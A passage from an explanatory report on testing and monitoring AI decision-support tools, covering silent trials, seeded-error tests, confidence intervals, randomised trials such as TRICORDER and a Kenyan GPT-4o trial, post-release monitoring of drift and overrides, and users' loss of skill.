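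All four explanations did better than no explanation because practitioners accepted more of the right recommendations. Naiseh found no significant difference between any of the conditions in how practitioners handled wrong ones. The figures are consistent with half of the recommendations being wrong. If so, practitioners accepted about 60% of right recommendations without an explanation and at least 90% with one. They accepted about 40% of wrong recommendations without an explanation and between 46% and 49% with one.

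The follow-up interviews helped explain the low ratings. One practitioner who saw that blood tests had the most influence wondered whether to check prescriptions on that factor alone. Several said they would be too busy to read explanations in everyday work. A team can learn from such comments what to fix, though it cannot tell from the ratings which explanation leads to the best decisions.

Preferences may also matter more over months than in a short experiment, because people can stop reading an explanation they find confusing. If two explanations lead to equally good decisions, the office can reasonably choose the one caseworkers like better. If the preferred explanation leads them to accept more false flags, the team should find out what they like about it, such as its length or wording, and try to build that into the other one.

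## How to test whether a tool meets the requirements

Developers can use old files to check whether at least 80% of the tool's errors carry an "uncertain" mark, but not whether the mark leads caseworkers to correct more errors, since nobody was using the tool when those files came in. Testing therefore takes several stages, each with more at stake than the last. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review about drugs for an irregular heartbeat, lists six. The table merges the review's two stages of work on past data and adds a test with seeded errors, which are wrong outputs that testers include on purpose.

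| Stage | In the invented office | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Stored data | Developers run the tool on closed files | Whether it works on files as they arrive |
| Silent trial | The tool scores new files, but caseworkers don't see the scores | How caseworkers respond to the scores |
| Seeded errors | Caseworkers judge closed files, some with wrong outputs | Whether they would use the tool in a normal week |
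| Early live use | A few caseworkers use the tool on real cases | Small or rare effects |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which caseworkers get the tool | Effects that take years to appear |
| Monitoring | The office keeps measuring after release | What would have happened without the tool |

### Stored data and the silent trial

The stored files should be more recent than those the developers used for training, and some should come from another office. Developers also have to remove anything a caseworker added after the decision. For example, a note from the home visit can reveal the answer and make the tool appear more accurate than it would be on new files, which have no such note.

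A silent trial tests whether a tool works on data as it comes in. *The silent trial* describes a model for predicting obstructive hydronephrosis, a kidney condition, in infants. Its AUC was 0.90 at first but fell to 0.50, no better than chance, in the silent trial, when no infant's treatment depended on it. The researchers found that the infants' ages and the side of the affected kidney were distributed differently than in the earlier data, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data.

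According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, this stage is also used to measure missing data, delays and how often the tool raises an alert. For the office, it is also the best chance to count missed cases, because caseworkers still read all 1,000 files and find the 20 cases the tool fails to flag. One month is a small sample. If the tool finds 80 of 100 cases, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%. Three months at the same rate would narrow this range to between 75% and 84%. The office can also record caseworkers' accuracy and speed without the tool, which it will need for later comparison.

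The office would have to set its own rules for the trial. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of oversight after deployment, cites a 2026 study by Tikhomirov and others that found no formal guidance for silent trials in health care. Managers should at least decide beforehand how long the trial will last and which results would stop the project.

### Designing a test with seeded errors

The silent trial provides realistic errors for the next stage, which is useful because errors that testers invent may be too obvious or unlike those the tool makes. The office can ask caseworkers to judge closed files with known outcomes, including some that the tool got wrong.

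The test needs to measure how well caseworkers do alone, how well the tool does alone, and how well caseworkers do with the tool. The office needs the first result to tell whether the tool helped, and the second to tell whether caseworkers made the tool's answers better or worse. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found 67 on diagnosis that compared clinicians with and without AI. Only 36 of these also reported how the AI did by itself.

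In 42 of the 67 studies, clinicians interpreted cases both with and without AI. Such experiments typically put the cases in random order or use a crossover design, in which participants switch conditions after a break long enough to forget the cases. In the office, half of the caseworkers would start with the tool and half without it, so that practice with the files doesn't favour either condition.

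A wrong flag is a fair test only if the caseworker could tell from the file that it is wrong. For example, a careful reader might see from the birth dates that some of the contacts behind the flag concern other people. If nothing in the file shows that the flag is wrong, a caseworker who rejects it is only guessing. Two senior colleagues who don't see the tool's output can check each file in advance. Caseworkers' results without the tool are a further check. If unaided caseworkers judge only 70% of these files correctly, a requirement to reject 80% of the wrong flags may be unrealistic.

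The test files should contain about the same share of errors as caseworkers' normal work, because people who find a mistake in every second file become suspicious. One in three of the office's flags is wrong, so 150 flagged files would contain 50 false flags. Ten caseworkers could judge 15 files each in about five hours. Misses are much rarer, so a test with 50 of them at the normal rate would require 2,200 unflagged files and more than 730 hours of reading. The office would have to use a higher share of misses and accept that caseworkers may be more alert than usual.

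Time pressure should also be realistic, since it can change how much people rely on a tool. Strong and colleagues recommend measuring reliance under different error rates and levels of time pressure. The office could run one session at the normal pace and another with less time per file.

Caseworkers should know in advance that the tool can be wrong, but not how often or where. In the debriefing, the testers first ask an open question, such as whether anything about the tool seemed odd, and then ask about errors. The order matters because direct questions prompt people, as they did in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment. The testers then show each caseworker the wrong flags she accepted and ask what she looked at. This may reveal that she never opened the contact history, which a faster link could fix, or that she saw the birth dates and trusted the tool anyway.

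### Is 42 out of 50 enough?

Suppose the criterion is that caseworkers reject at least 80% of wrong flags, and they reject 42 of the 50. The rate is 84%, but another 50 wrong flags would probably give a slightly different one. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If the office repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval works well for small samples:

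(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is 0.84, *n* is 50, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from 71.5% to 91.7%. Since the true rate could be above or below 80%, the test has not shown whether caseworkers meet the criterion.

To show a rejection rate above 80% with 50 wrong flags, caseworkers would have to reject at least 46 of them. If the observed rate stayed at 84%, the office would need about 385 wrong flags for the whole confidence interval to be above 80%. The office also has to count how many of the 100 correct flags caseworkers reject, because a caseworker who rejected every flag would score 100% on the wrong ones.

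The formula assumes that the 50 decisions are independent, but each caseworker made five of them. One who never looks at birth dates will make the same mistake repeatedly, so her five answers contain less information than one answer each from five people. Statisticians allow for this with a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of answers per person, and *ρ* measures how similar one person's answers are to each other, where 0 means no more similar than answers from different people. If *ρ* is 0.125 and each caseworker gives five answers, the design effect is 1.5. The 50 answers then carry about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the interval widens to 68–93%.

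When each person gives many answers, even a slight similarity among that person's answers matters. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, also assumed a design effect of 1.5 when they planned a trial in Kenya. With about 90 patients per clinician, this corresponds to a *ρ* below 0.01.

Having the same caseworkers work both with and without the tool gives a more precise estimate of how much it helps, because differences in skill between them largely cancel out. But the ten caseworkers should not all judge the same 15 files, because the result would then depend on only five wrong flags.

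### First use on real cases

DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for early evaluations in which clinicians use a decision-support system on real patients. It was published in 2022 after 151 experts from 18 countries agreed on it. The checklist, as presented in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, has 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones. Researchers should state which problem the system addresses, who will use it, where it fits into care and what effect it should have. The abstract should also cover the number of patients and users, the main safety measures and the human factors studied, such as how easily people can use the system.

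Other guidelines cover later trials. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, SPIRIT-AI covers the trial plan and CONSORT-AI covers the report of results, including an analysis of errors. Like DECIDE-AI, both set out what researchers should report, so a study can follow them fully and still show that a tool doesn't work. An office outside medicine could use most of the DECIDE-AI items by replacing "patients" with "cases".

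According to *New Reporting Guidelines for Healthcare AIs Released*, the guideline does not ask evaluators to measure users' trust in clinical AI because there is no commonly accepted way to do so. *Real world human LLM interactions*, in which physicians rated answers to clinical questions with and without knowing the source, concludes that satisfaction alone may not be a reliable way to validate such tools. An early evaluation should therefore record what people do, including how often they open the tool and when they override it.

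*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week evaluation of SHAKED, an emergency-department system built on several language models. The evaluation covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the system. Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as appropriate, and the researchers detected no harm to patients. But physicians' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% of opportunities over the four weeks. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

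The odds that a physician would open the system also fell by 28% with each additional hour of a shift. At that rate, a physician with a 50% chance of opening it early in a shift would have a 21% chance four hours later. Yesil attributes this to fatigue, although crowding later in a shift could have the same effect. The odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations, so some of the decline may have been sensible, if physicians learned where the system was worth their time. An experiment that requires every participant to look at the AI's answer would not have detected these differences in use.

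Early users may also be unusually keen. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that helps hospital clinicians search and summarise records. In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians held 482 conversations with it, or about 17 each. After the whole hospital received it, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations in five months, or about three each per month. Some users probably joined late, which lowers that average, and more than half of clinicians still used the assistant at least weekly. But an office that planned its staffing around the pilot would have expected far more use per person than it got.

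### What randomised trials found

In a randomised trial, researchers assign the tool at random, so the groups should otherwise differ only by chance. They usually randomise whole practices or individual clinicians rather than patients, because a clinician who used the tool for only some patients might apply what she learned from it to the others. That would make the tool's effect look smaller than it is.

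The UK trial TRICORDER tested a stethoscope with AI that detects signs of heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) and valve disease (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*). The trial randomly assigned 96 general practices to receive training and the stethoscopes, and 109 to continue as usual. The practices had more than 1.5 million registered patients. After 12 months, the rate of new heart-failure diagnoses in the practices given stethoscopes was 0.94 times that of the control group, which was not a significant difference (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02).

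The main reason was that many doctors did not use the device consistently, according to Medcalf in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*. It added steps to appointments and did not work well with the electronic records, and in some practices its use declined over time. The 972 users recorded 12,725 examinations, an average of about 13 each in a year. Even if every examination had been of a different patient, fewer than 2% of the patients in those practices would have had one. If those patients had average risk and the device had doubled their rate of diagnosis, the overall rate would have risen by less than 2%, which is too small a change for the trial to have detected.

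Doctors diagnosed heart failure nearly twice as often in patients they examined with the stethoscope as in those they examined without it. But this comparison wasn't randomised, and doctors probably used the stethoscope more often on patients with symptoms. The randomised result shows the effect of giving practices the stethoscope, which a health service needs to know before buying thousands of them. It doesn't show how well the stethoscope would work if doctors used it routinely.

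Agweyu and colleagues avoided part of this problem by having the software start automatically. Their 2026 trial covered 16 private clinics in Kenya, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide most of the care. A language model, GPT-4o, read what the officer entered and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the officer could ignore. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with this system and 51 without it, and analysed data from 9,347 patients.

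A panel of family doctors reviewed 2,000 of the consultations. The odds of an appropriate recorded diagnosis were 74% higher with the system, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. But treatment failure, such as returning with unresolved symptoms or needing emergency care within 14 days, did not fall significantly. It occurred in 2.2% of patients with the system and 2.0% without it.

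These percentages slightly favour the control group, but after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the system, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 24 control patients and 329 patients with the system, while another had 585 control patients and 90 with the system. Neither the unadjusted nor the adjusted result shows a clear effect. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

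Several things could explain why better diagnoses did not lead to fewer treatment failures. About 98% of patients in each group had none, which left little room for improvement. The clinics already had regular audits and feedback. Officers could also copy the system's suggestions into the record, so the notes may have improved more than the care.

Officers also often failed to follow good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 outputs with a red alert and rated 92% of them as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response justified in only 28.4%. Automatic display therefore meant that clinicians no longer had to open the tool, but they still relied on it too little.

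Tools can improve results in everyday practice. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Taylor and colleagues in which nurses used an AI tool to judge how urgently patients needed care. The nurses more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. Such a tool may fit into nurses' work more easily than an extra device because they already make this judgement for every patient.

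### What studies seldom measure

Of the 140 health-care studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 121 reported positive results. The researchers warn against treating this as a measure of how well such tools work, because the studies measured very different outcomes and many took place in controlled settings. The review covers publications from January 2015 to October 2025, so it includes neither TRICORDER nor the Kenyan trial.

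| What the studies measured or examined | Number |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with AI against clinicians alone | 86 of 140 |
| Trust, by any method | 57 of 140 |
| Trust, through behaviour such as overrides | 17 of 140 |
| Trust, compared with whether the AI was right | 6 of 140 |
| Mainly how organisations introduce AI | 11 of 140 |
| Patient outcomes, in studies of treatment decisions | 4 of 26 |

Only six of the 140 studies used a calibration measure, which is needed to show whether clinicians trust the AI at the right times. Strong and colleagues recommend combining trust ratings, observed behaviour and calibration measures. They also point out that speed figures can leave out the work a tool creates, such as checking outputs, dealing with false alarms and explaining the tool to colleagues.

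Patient outcomes are difficult to measure because serious events are rare. In Kenya, 17 patients in the control group and 14 in the group with the system died or went to hospital. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. A small office cannot run a trial of that size, but several offices could use the same measures and pool their results.

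### What to monitor after release

A tool that passed every test can still get worse, and so can the way people use it. The office should therefore monitor caseworkers' behaviour together with *drift*, which is a change over time in the incoming data or in how well the model's predictions fit the outcomes.

| Measure | Possible warning sign | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides by confidence level | Caseworkers override high and low scores equally often | The scores are no longer calibrated |
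| Review time | Caseworkers spend much less time on each flagged file | Better quotations make checking faster |
| Missed cases | A random sample of unflagged files contains more of them | Chance |
| Drift | The tool flags 20% of files instead of 12% | More families need help |
| Skill without the tool | Caseworkers make more mistakes when they work unaided | The test files were harder |

The total number of overrides can hide caseworkers' mistakes. In the improved version of the office's tool, six of the 60 flags with a 90% score are wrong, and so are 34 of the 60 with a 43% score. Caseworkers who recognised every false flag would override 40 flags. Caseworkers who overrode 20 flags in each group would reach the same total, but at least 14 of their overrides in the first group would be mistakes, and they would accept at least 14 false flags in the second.

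Detecting a rise in missed cases can take several months. A random tenth of the unflagged files contains about two missed cases in an average month, but it would contain four or more in about 13% of months even if nothing had changed. Over three months the expected number is six, and finding 12 or more would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

The office can't rely on voluntary feedback alone to monitor the tool. Yuksel reports that clinicians gave less feedback once the assistant was in routine use, and concludes that hospitals also need automated monitoring. Software logs can show that caseworkers open the tool less often on Friday afternoons, but not why. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues therefore combined consultation data with information from 42 staff members to study the use of an AI system in the same Kenyan clinic network (*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences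 and adoption patterns*, 2026).

Someone also needs the authority to act on the figures. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many proposals for assigning responsibility and withdrawing failing models, but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, change or retire models. Before release, the office could name a manager who must pause the tool if, for example, the number of missed cases doubles over three months.

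### Skill without the tool

Like Bainbridge in 1983, Agweyu and colleagues warn that people can lose their skills when they rely on automation. They cite a 2025 observational study by Budzyń and others, which examined whether doctors who perform colonoscopies lose skill after using AI. Such a study cannot easily separate the effect of the AI from other changes in a clinic over the same period.

There is little evidence beyond this. Strong and colleagues found that few of the 140 studies mentioned loss of skill and none had systematically followed clinicians over time to measure it. They also say a tool might instead help less experienced clinicians learn faster. The Kenyan trial lasted about three months and did not test how officers performed once the system was off.

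The office could measure skill by having caseworkers judge some files without the tool every six months and comparing the results with those from the silent trial. If some teams receive the tool later, they can serve as a comparison group. Strong and colleagues suggest that tools should encourage users to reason for themselves before seeing the AI's answer, and should not always be on. Judging files without the tool would also give caseworkers practice in reasoning for themselves.

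Small losses would be hard to detect. If unaided accuracy fell from 92% to 88%, the office would need about 880 files in each round, or more than 290 hours of reading, for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. It may need fewer files if it tests on difficult ones. If accuracy on those fell from 70% to 55%, about 160 files per round would be enough.
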